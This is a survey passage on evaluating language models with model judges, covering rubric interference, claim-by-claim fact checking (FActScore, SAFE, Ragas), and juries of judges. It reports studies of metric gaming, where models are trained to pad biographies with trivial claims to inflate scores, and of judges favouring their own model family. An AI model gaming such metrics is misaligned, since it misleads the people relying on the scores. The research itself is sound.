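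CheckEval puts related questions into the same prompt instead of using separate calls, because a pilot experiment showed no noticeable difference between asking them together and asking them one at a time. Its gains therefore come from narrower questions and simpler answers.

TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write a new checklist for every prompt. If a user asks for a 250-word letter, one question on the checklist might be whether the letter has about 250 words. *AutoChecklist* (2026) presents a software library with ten ready-made configurations of published checklist methods.

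Generated checklists don't help every judge. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared TICK's prompts with five other ways of generating a checklist. Eight judges answered the checklist questions and then gave an overall verdict. In pairwise comparison, six of the eight did worst with no checklist. Results were mixed when the judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, and four judges did worse with a basic generated checklist than with none. The human scores in that test were noisy, with correlations between annotators of 0.35 on the easy prompts and 0.52 on the hard ones, so a real benefit could have been hard to detect.

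### How criteria interfere with each other

Even narrow criteria can affect one another when they share a call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines this directly. The researchers kept the response and a target criterion fixed and changed the criteria around it in four ways:

- adding criteria, from the target alone to the full rubric
- removing criteria from a larger set
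- reordering the same criteria
- inserting irrelevant criteria from other conversations

A consistent judge would give the same verdict on the target every time.

The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They assessed HealthBench's medical conversations with met-or-unmet criteria, answers to ResearchQA's scientific questions on a scale from 0 to 4, and responses to FLASK's general instructions on three skills, each scored from 1 to 5. The researchers capped the rubrics at ten criteria.

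On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of samples when it judged the criteria together and then separately. Random variation can't explain this, because all the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. If a sample had ten criteria, 98% agreement on each would still leave about 82% of samples fully matching (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

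Qwen3-32B's joint and separate verdicts agreed on 88.7% of individual criteria. They matched fully on only 36% of samples because a single mismatch rules out a full match. If mismatches were independent, a sample with nine criteria would match fully 0.887^9 of the time, or 34%. The test set appears to have had only 50 HealthBench samples, so 36% would be 18 of them.

On HealthBench, judging two criteria together changed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, and judging eight together changed about 12%, so one extra criterion caused most of the effect. Reordering the full set changed 10%, and adding irrelevant criteria changed 11%. On ResearchQA, where the judge had five levels to choose from, reordering changed 26% and irrelevant criteria changed 27%.

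A judge's scores can shift when it rates several skills together instead of separately. In one case from FLASK, a chatbot filled in a missing term with "business ethics management" but cited no source. Judging factuality alone, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 because the idea was accurate but unsupported. When it judged all three skills together, it stressed the missing evidence and gave factuality a 2, while the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

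To reduce the interference, the researchers trained each judge on its own separate judgments, a form of self-distillation that needs no human labels. The judge writes a joint evaluation, and a slowly updated copy of the judge processes the analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in the prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. The table shows the share of samples on which all joint verdicts matched the separate ones, before and after training.

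| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |

Training helped most on ResearchQA and made no difference for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Even in the best result, about four in ten samples had at least one mismatch.

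A verdict can match the separate one and still be wrong. The researchers also compared the HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when it judged them jointly and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. Llama 3.1 8B also did slightly better jointly, while the two larger Qwen models did slightly better separately. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts were more consistent with its separate ones, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, and on such a small test set a gap of four points is only about 20 verdicts. Still, these results don't justify treating separate verdicts as the correct ones.

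Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) also found that the order of criteria matters. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, they had six open-weight judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, all in one prompt and without explanations. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift in an average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Averaging scores over several orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in half of the judge-dataset combinations.

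Separate calls remove this effect, but Xu and colleagues found that judges also favour certain positions in the list of possible scores, such as whichever level comes last. Separate calls don't remove this bias, because it can occur with a single criterion. For most of the judges, it was stronger with two levels than with three or five, so a two-level scale isn't automatically safer.

A judge's verdicts can change without its overall accuracy falling, because some changes correct mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent low-cost models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, judge criteria both jointly and separately on nine sets of human-labelled judgments. They compared these models with two cheaper classifiers, which always read the whole rubric at once. Switching between joint and separate judging changed some figures but not the main conclusions,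 which were that the classifiers could often replace the models and that both kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. This indirect evidence suggests that joint judging may be good enough for capable judges on fairly short texts, at least when only average accuracy matters.

### Checking criteria on long outputs

Long outputs are harder to judge, because the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many pages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to test judges on long outputs. It has 2,458 checks, each pairing an output with one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 checks, the output is an AI-written research report, with an average length of 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is the full record of a coding agent's work, including commands and failed attempts,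 with an average length of 49,400 tokens.

Two groups labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the checks, for a kappa of 0.81. Peng and colleagues then resolved the disagreements. They had already removed criteria that were subjective, that combined several conditions or that could not be verified, so the results probably overstate how well judges perform with ordinary rubrics.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing scores 50.

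| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators. Smaller judges fell much further behind when judging coding agents, where criteria about tool use were especially hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 on the tool-use criteria and at least 86 on every other coding category.

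Peng and colleagues found two main types of error. In one, the judge counts partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In the other, it adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording. In one example, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and similar secrets, and never to mention that rule. It correctly refused to show a user a secret key, but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had refused to show the key, even though it had revealed the rule.

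Judges with similar scores made different errors. On coding agents, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A correction for one judge can also harm another. Telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding agents by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

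Peng and colleagues also tested judging several criteria in one call, using six models on a fifth of the benchmark. This made little consistent difference on research reports. On coding agents, every model lost accuracy, often more than ten points, once a call contained four or five criteria. The benefit of separate calls is clearest for coding agents, where the judge must search a long record for different evidence for each criterion.

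### How small errors combine

An accuracy of 90% per criterion sounds high, but its effect on the final result depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a response truly meets all of them. If the response passes only when the judge marks every criterion as met, and the errors are independent, it passes with probability

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The rule rejects about 88% of perfect responses. It would still reject 18% if the judge were 99% accurate on each criterion, and the judge would need about 99.5% accuracy to reduce that to 10%.

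A pass is still some evidence that a response meets every criterion. A response that fails exactly one criterion passes only if the judge misses that fault and judges the other 19 criteria correctly, a probability of 0.1 × 0.9^19, or 1.4%. A perfect response is therefore nine times as likely to pass, although few responses of either kind do.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If a judge's mistakes all fell on the same responses, 90% of perfect responses would pass instead of 12%. A halo effect could move the pass rate toward 90%, because a judge that rates a response highly overall tends to approve it on every criterion. But it would then also approve faulty responses that it rates highly overall.

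An average over criteria is much less sensitive. If a response truly meets a share *p* of the criteria and the judge is right with probability *a* on met and unmet ones alike, the expected score is

score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so a true 80% appears as 74%. A true 60% appears as 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same.

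On a single response with 20 criteria, random errors typically move the score by about 7 points in either direction. Averaging over many responses removes most of that error but leaves the shift from 80% to 74%. A lenient judge can instead shift the score upward, as on factual accuracy in CHARM-100, where a true rate of 72% was measured as 81%. If the judge is more lenient toward some systems than others, it can still reverse their ranking.

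### Criteria that belong together

Separate calls work best when each criterion makes sense alone. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as having independent criteria, but criteria in real rubrics often depend on each other. In RiceChem, for example, credit for a partial explanation depends on whether the student has earned credit for a full one. A joint call at least shows the judge both criteria. With separate calls, code can discard the partial credit when the student has earned full credit.

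Seeing related criteria may also help a judge understand a vague one, as the paper that reports the interference tests acknowledges. This might explain why the paper's two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the whole rubric, although nobody has tested that explanation.

A judge given one criterion still sees the entire response, so an evaluator can ask about qualities of the whole, such as whether the parts contradict each other or whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. But some qualities, such as clarity, are hard to judge with a yes or no. Lee and colleagues point out that a long text may be clear in the first half and confused in the second, and neither answer describes it well.

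A total can also miss how strengths and faults combine. Lee and colleagues had three people fill in the CheckEval checklist for 20 news summaries, with about 25 questions for each of four qualities. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with other people's ratings of the same summaries on an ordinary five-point scale. Differences between the raters explain some of the gap, but some may come from judgments about the whole summary that the individual questions did not capture.

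## Breaking a response into claims and checking each

Even when a judge scores a criterion such as factual accuracy in a separate call, it gives one verdict on the whole response, which seldom suits a long answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 facts in the average ChatGPT biography. Forty percent of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. Claim checking therefore splits up the response instead of the grading standard. A language model lists the claims in the response, and a judge checks whether the evidence supports each one.

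### One biography, claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented botanist: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist. She was born in Uppsala in 1904. She led an expedition to Greenland in 1936 and discovered two species of moss there." Most of this matches the reference article, but in the article the expedition was in 1938 and she discovered the mosses in Iceland.

First, a language model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, replacing words such as "she" and "there", a step called decontextualisation. Next, a search program looks for evidence, often using the claim as the query. Finally, the judge labels each claim, and a formula combines the labels.

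| Claim after splitting | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Article | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Swedish | Marta Lindqvist was Swedish | agrees | supported |
| She was a botanist | Marta Lindqvist was a botanist | agrees | supported |
| She was born in Uppsala | Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala | agrees | supported |
| She was born in 1904 | Marta Lindqvist was born in 1904 | agrees | supported |
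| She led an expedition to Greenland | Marta Lindqvist led an expedition to Greenland | agrees | supported |
| The expedition was in 1936 | Marta Lindqvist's Greenland expedition was in 1936 | 1938 | contradicted |
| She discovered two species of moss there | Marta Lindqvist discovered two species of moss in Greenland | Iceland | contradicted |

The article supports five of the seven claims, so the biography scores 71%. The labels also show an editor which two details to fix.

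*EvoTrustRAG* (2026), for example, prompts the splitter to keep dates, quantities and negations, and to separate joined statements if one half could be true and the other false. The judge can also label a claim "not enough information", which would be right for the mosses if the article didn't mention them. An answer fails if any claim is contradicted or lacks evidence. This rule is as sensitive to small judging errors as a rubric that requires every criterion to be met.

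### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore uses the more forgiving rule from the example, the share of supported claims. For a response *y* with a list of claims A_y, and a knowledge source *C* such as Wikipedia, it is

f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, where f(y) is the share of claims in response y that the source supports. The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this roughly meets these conditions, whereas checking a debate about economic policy would not.

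Freelancers checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. But an unsupported claim isn't always false. The researchers re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found five that were subjective, three that the freelancers had labelled wrongly and one on which Wikipedia was inconsistent.

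Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. The results depended heavily on whether the model was given evidence. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it put InstructGPT's score at 82%, nearly double the human figure. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 48%. A jury of models that share the same factual errors could also overestimate the score when judging from memory.

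For each of the three systems, at least one automatic version came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. A close match is weak evidence that individual labels are correct, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in the total. Random labels would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small LLaMA model did, but its totals were sometimes further from the human score because most of its errors were wrong approvals.

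SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits responses with the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites the claims to stand alone and discards irrelevant ones. A language model can then send several search queries about a claim before judging it. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. The annotators had worked from Wikipedia, so some disagreements may reflect different evidence rather than worse judgment.

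The choice of search tool may matter less for the total numbers of supported and unsupported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia retriever, and the resulting counts correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

FActScore measures only precision, so a biography that consists of the sentence "Marta Lindqvist was a botanist" scores 100%. In Min and colleagues' tests, Alpaca 65B gave 17 facts per biography and GPT-4 gave 61, a difference that precision ignores. Wei and colleagues' answer is F1@K, where *K* is the number of supported facts a reader would want. With *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims,

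precision = S / (S + N)

recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. With K = 10, the Lindqvist biography has a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@10 of 0.59. The one-sentence biography has an F1@10 of 0.18.

The result depends on *K*, which the evaluator chooses. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178.

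### Checking an answer against retrieved passages

Many chatbots first retrieve passages from a document collection and then answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, use claim checking to measure whether such an answer sticks to its passages. One prompt turns the answer into a list of statements. A second gives the judge the passages and the whole list, and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no for each statement. The faithfulness score is

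F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the passages support.

The formula is the same as FActScore's, but the evidence is whatever the system retrieved. If it had retrieved a page that wrongly dated Lindqvist's expedition to 1936, the date would count as faithful. A high score therefore means that the chatbot invented little, but its documents may still be wrong.

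Es and colleagues tested the score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once from memory, and two annotators chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score agreed with the annotators 95% of the time. Agreement was 72% when ChatGPT gave each answer a mark out of ten, and 54% when it chose between the two answers directly. This was a fairly easy test for claim checking, because the pages covered events after the model's training data ended, so answers from memory probably contained many unsupported statements. The score's finer scale may also explain part of its advantage over marks out of ten, since it produces fewer ties, which the researchers broke at random.

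### How finely to split

The Lindqvist biography scored 71% when every detail was a separate claim. A splitter that leaves related details together might produce four claims: she was a Swedish botanist, she was born in Uppsala in 1904, she led an expedition to Greenland in 1936, and she discovered two species of moss there. The article supports only the first two, so the score falls to 50% although the text hasn't changed.

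In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. Depending on the splitter, the average biography contained between 20 and 44 claims, and the average FActScore ranged from 24% to 35%. The 24% came from a splitter that relied on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The other splitters all prompted a language model and gave averages between 33% and 35%. They also all ranked GPT-4 above ChatGPT, while the parser-based splitter ranked ChatGPT higher. So a bad splitter can change a ranking, but reasonable splitters may give similar average scores even when one produces twice as many claims as another.

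Larger claims keep details together but don't allow partial credit. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid this trade-off in *TriQua* by storing a core statement with separate qualifiers. For the expedition, the core would be that Lindqvist led an expedition to Greenland, and the qualifier would be the year 1936. The judge sees both but can reject the year alone, in which case the statement earns half credit.

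A comparison of TriQua with two earlier methods used 157 ChatGPT biographies and five open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-5. Scores from all three methods correlated closely with human scores, at between 0.86 and 0.91. TriQua had the smallest average error with every model, but its advantage over the next best method was usually less than one percentage point. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters did about as well as one with 397 billion. So with current models, neither the splitting method nor the size of the judge seems to matter much for biographies of this kind. However, the typical error of about eight points per biography is large for grading a single text. The human scores also came from FActScore's own atomic claims, which may favour methods that split text similarly.

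### Claims that lose their context

A splitter can change the meaning of a claim by leaving something out. If the last claim about Lindqvist becomes "She discovered two species of moss", without "there", the article supports it, so the check misses the error and the score rises from 71% to 86%.

Perhaps more often, missing context makes a true claim impossible to verify, because a search for "He was a director" doesn't show who "he" is. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, found that the average FActScore of a set of biographies rose from 33% to 46% when a language model restored the context after splitting. The average reached 62% with another pipeline, which restored the context before splitting and also showed it to the judge during checking. These changes are much larger than the differences between most splitters.

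A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Restoring context can repeat the same true detail in many claims, which inflates the score. It can also add an error to a correct claim. If "She was born in Uppsala" becomes "Marta Lindqvist, who led the 1936 Greenland expedition, was born in Uppsala", the judge may reject the correct birthplace because the date is wrong. DnDScore therefore gives the judge both versions and asks it to verify only the short one, with the longer one for context.

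Names can be ambiguous too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes paragraphs that mix facts about different people with the same name. FActScore can count every claim in such a paragraph as supported because each is true of someone, even though no one person fits the whole description. The paper's proposed correction, D-FActScore, groups claims that appear to be about one person and checks each group against that person's entry.

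Current splitters seem to make few outright mistakes when the text is simple. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misstated the response, and 13 others (about 3%) needed outside context to make sense.

### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a text into claims always gives more detail, but it doesn't always lead to a better decision about the whole text. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by asking several judges whether texts were fully supported, with and without splitting. They used FActScore's splitter, which makes claims as small as possible, VeriScore's, which extracts only verifiable claims, and Wice's, which produced more claims than one of the others and fewer than the other in the tests below.

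The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built for fact-checking.

| Text | Judge | No splitting | VeriScore splitter | Wice splitter | FActScore splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
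| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and hurt strong ones. The table supports this only in part, since GPT-4o mini gained two points with VeriScore's splitter but lost seven with FActScore's. The gains are also small, since two points is only about four of the 184 ChatGPT answers, but the losses are harder to dismiss.

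They explain this as a trade-off between easier questions and extra noise. Let A(k) be the judge's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Without splitting, performance is A(k_o) × (1 − e), where k_o is the complexity of the original text and *e* is the chance of an error in the search for evidence. With splitting, it is A(k_d) × (1 − E), where k_d is the complexity of the separate claims. These claims are simpler, so A(k_d) is higher, but *E* includes errors from splitting and from many separate searches.

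Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak judge whose accuracy is 60% on whole texts and 80% on claims goes from 0.57 to 0.68, while a strong judge that improves from 90% to 95% drops from 0.86 to 0.81. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of noise separately, so we can use the formula to explain the pattern but not to predict when a particular system should split responses into claims.

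Another experiment varied the length of the text and the number of claims it was split into. On single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. On texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was at most the number of sentences, a far coarser split than FActScore's.

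Asking a model to find and repair splitting errors helped. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and FActScore's splitter, accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0. The judge had scored 65.3 on the unsplit text, so most of this improvement only recovered the accuracy lost by splitting.

In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting text into claims had almost no effect on GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four, and the paper advises against it unless it clearly helps. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some judges do best with claims that could be split further, and describes a small model trained to choose the claim size for each judge.

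*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped only when each small claim came with its own matching evidence. When every claim came with the same evidence, gathered for the original statement, splitting didn't improve results on two datasets and could make them worse. For Lindqvist, matching the evidence would mean retrieving one passage about the expedition's date and another about the mosses. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that judges often approved an unsplit statement when the evidence supported only part of it.

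### Padding with trivial claims

Any score that counts claims equally rewards easy ones. Suppose the chatbot adds that Lindqvist was a person, was a scientist and studied plants. Eight of the ten claims are now true, so precision rises from 71% to 80%. F1@10 rises more, from 0.59 to 0.80, because the added claims also count towards the target of ten facts.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write trivial or repetitive biographies. Mistral 7B's FActScore rose from 54% for ordinary biographies to 83% for trivial ones and 78% for repetitive ones. Its precision score from SAFE rose from 62% to 85% for trivial biographies and 81% for repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82% with trivial biographies, compared with Mistral's 54% for ordinary ones.

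Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the judge checks them. It weights each claim *c* by how surprising it is, given a list *H* of facts that are true of almost anyone with a biography:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A nearly certain claim, such as "Marta Lindqvist was a person", has a weight close to 0. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. "She was a scientist" follows from "she was a botanist", so Core can't count both. With this filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 50%, its trivial ones 36% and its repetitive ones 22%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.7%.

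### Omissions and false impressions

Claim checking is best at catching false details in a fluent answer. A general judge may rate the Lindqvist biography highly because it is clear and specific, but a claim checker examines the expedition's date separately, however well the rest reads. Claim checking does little to catch problems that aren't in any single claim.

Suppose the article also says that Lindqvist lost her university post for faking specimen records. A biography that omits this keeps the same FActScore. Min and colleagues give a real example, a ChatGPT-style biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she regained her place and became queen. F1@K rewards a longer answer, but it counts any true fact, including unimportant ones. A rubric written for the question can specifically require the missing fact.

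Claims that are each true can also give a false impression when combined. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him and she later goes out with John. If the outing with John is told first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence. The researchers built a benchmark of such stories from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events and rewrote them in a different order.

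Zheng, Lapata and Pan measured how well judges separated accurate summaries from misleading ones. A score of 50 means a misleading summary is as likely as an accurate one to get the higher rating, and 100 means perfect separation. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, scored 50.5. The same model scored 64.2 when it read and rated the whole summary, the best result among the existing methods but still poor. Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual claims, and it beat the other claim-based methods by more than eight points. Without such a check, a stronger judge would probably help little, because the accurate and misleading summaries break down into nearly the same claims.

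## Juries of several models

Rubrics and claim checks change the question a judge answers, but the answer still comes from one model, so any leniency or bias towards its own writing affects the verdict. A jury reduces this dependence. *RoPoLL* (2026) defines a jury as a set of judges that share a rubric and a parser but run on different underlying models. Each judge works alone, and a voting function combines their verdicts into one.

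### Five voting rules

Suppose five judges score a response from 1 to 5, and the response needs a 4 to pass. Judges A and B each give it a 5, C gives it a 4, D a 2 and E a 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | three of five judges give at least 4 | pass |
| Median | middle score is 4 | pass |
| Mean | 17 / 5 = 3.4 | fail |
| Weighted mean | weights 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 give 42 / 10 = 4.2 | pass |
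| Unanimity | D and E give less than 4 | fail |

The weights might reflect how well each judge has matched human scores in the past. They can determine the outcome. For example, if D had a weight of 3, E had 4 and the others had 1 each, the weighted mean would be 2.4.

With an odd number of judges and a fixed pass mark, the majority and the median always agree, because the median reaches the mark exactly when more than half of the scores do. The mean also depends on how low the low scores are. If E had given a 4 instead of a 1, the mean would be 4.0 and the response would pass, while the median would stay at 4. This sensitivity is useful if E's low score reflects a serious fault in the response, but harmful if E malfunctioned. In RoPoLL's tests, the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the samples in one multilingual dataset.

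Judges from different model families may have different biases, which can partly cancel when a jury combines their verdicts. Sampling one model repeatedly averages out random variation but can't remove a bias that appears in every run. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was perfectly consistent in Han and Kim's test but often disagreed with human votes, so more runs would hardly have helped.

### Three small models against GPT-4

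Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed juries of small models as a replacement for a single large judge. Their jury consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which come from three different companies. In the first test, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and the majority won. These are the kappas with human annotators on three sets of questions:

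| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 did worse than a program that searched each answer for the reference text and scored a kappa of 0.651. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two texts. They rewrote the prompt to tell it not to overthink the task or worry about facts outside it, and GPT-4's kappa rose to 0.725. The same prompt cut GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the jury's to 0.699.

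GPT-4 therefore beat the jury when both used the prompt written for GPT-4 and lost with the standard one, which the researchers had chosen for its average agreement across all the judges. When each side uses its better prompt, the jury leads by 0.763 to 0.725, a much smaller gap than the 0.136 in the main comparison.

The second test used Arena-Hard questions. Each judge scored a system's responses against a baseline on a five-point scale, and the jury took the mean because the three judges often had no majority. The jury's ranking had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.778 for the jury and 0.667 for GPT-4. With nine systems, this means the jury put four pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 put six.

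Verga and colleagues also measured how far each system's accuracy according to the judge differed from its accuracy according to people, using questions that require several searches. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. A large spread means that a judge is more lenient toward some systems than others, which can change their ranking. At the prices of the time, the jury cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

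A single member often matched or beat the jury. Haiku did so on HotpotQA and on Bamboogle, a set of multi-search questions, where it scored 0.898 to the jury's 0.896. On a multi-search version of HotpotQA, Command R scored 0.886 to the jury's 0.871. But the best member changed from test to test, and an evaluator without human labels can't know which one to pick.

Later studies have found similarly small differences between a jury and its best member. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), three judges assessed chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The single judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with human consensus, and their majority vote had 0.74. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61% accuracy, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge,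 with three times as many calls. A jury can only correct a mistake that most of its members avoid. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the jury did not beat the best judge, which the paper attributes to shared errors.

An evaluator who has human labels can test many juries and keep the one that agrees with them most. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot support for people in crisis, compared the verdicts of 455 three-judge juries with labels from three clinicians. The best jury combined Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average kappa with the individual clinicians was 0.732, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.640. The paper warns against concluding that the jury is more expert, since a majority vote of three is less noisy than one clinician's label. The paper also seems to have used the same labels to choose the jury and to score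 it, which would inflate its kappa.

### Diluting self-preference

Juries can weaken self-preference because a judge that favours its own response has only one vote. Suppose three judges assess a faulty response that one of them wrote. The two outsiders each approve it 20% of the time, but the model that wrote it approves it 50% of the time. If the votes are independent, the majority approves it with probability

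0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

If all three judges approved it 20% of the time, the jury would approve it 10% of the time. Self-preference adds 30 points to one judge's approval rate but only about 10 to the jury's. If the jury averages scores, a bonus of *b* points from one of *n* judges raises the result by b/n.

The dilution disappears if every member has the same preference. Three judges that each approve the faulty response 50% of the time also produce a majority for it 50% of the time, and even two such judges would raise the jury's rate to 35%. Judges can share a preference when they are related to the model they judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked answers from other models in their family too favourably, by about as much as they did their own. Hiding the models' names didn't remove the bias, and revealing them slightly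 reduced it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to them, so judges from different companies may still share preferences.

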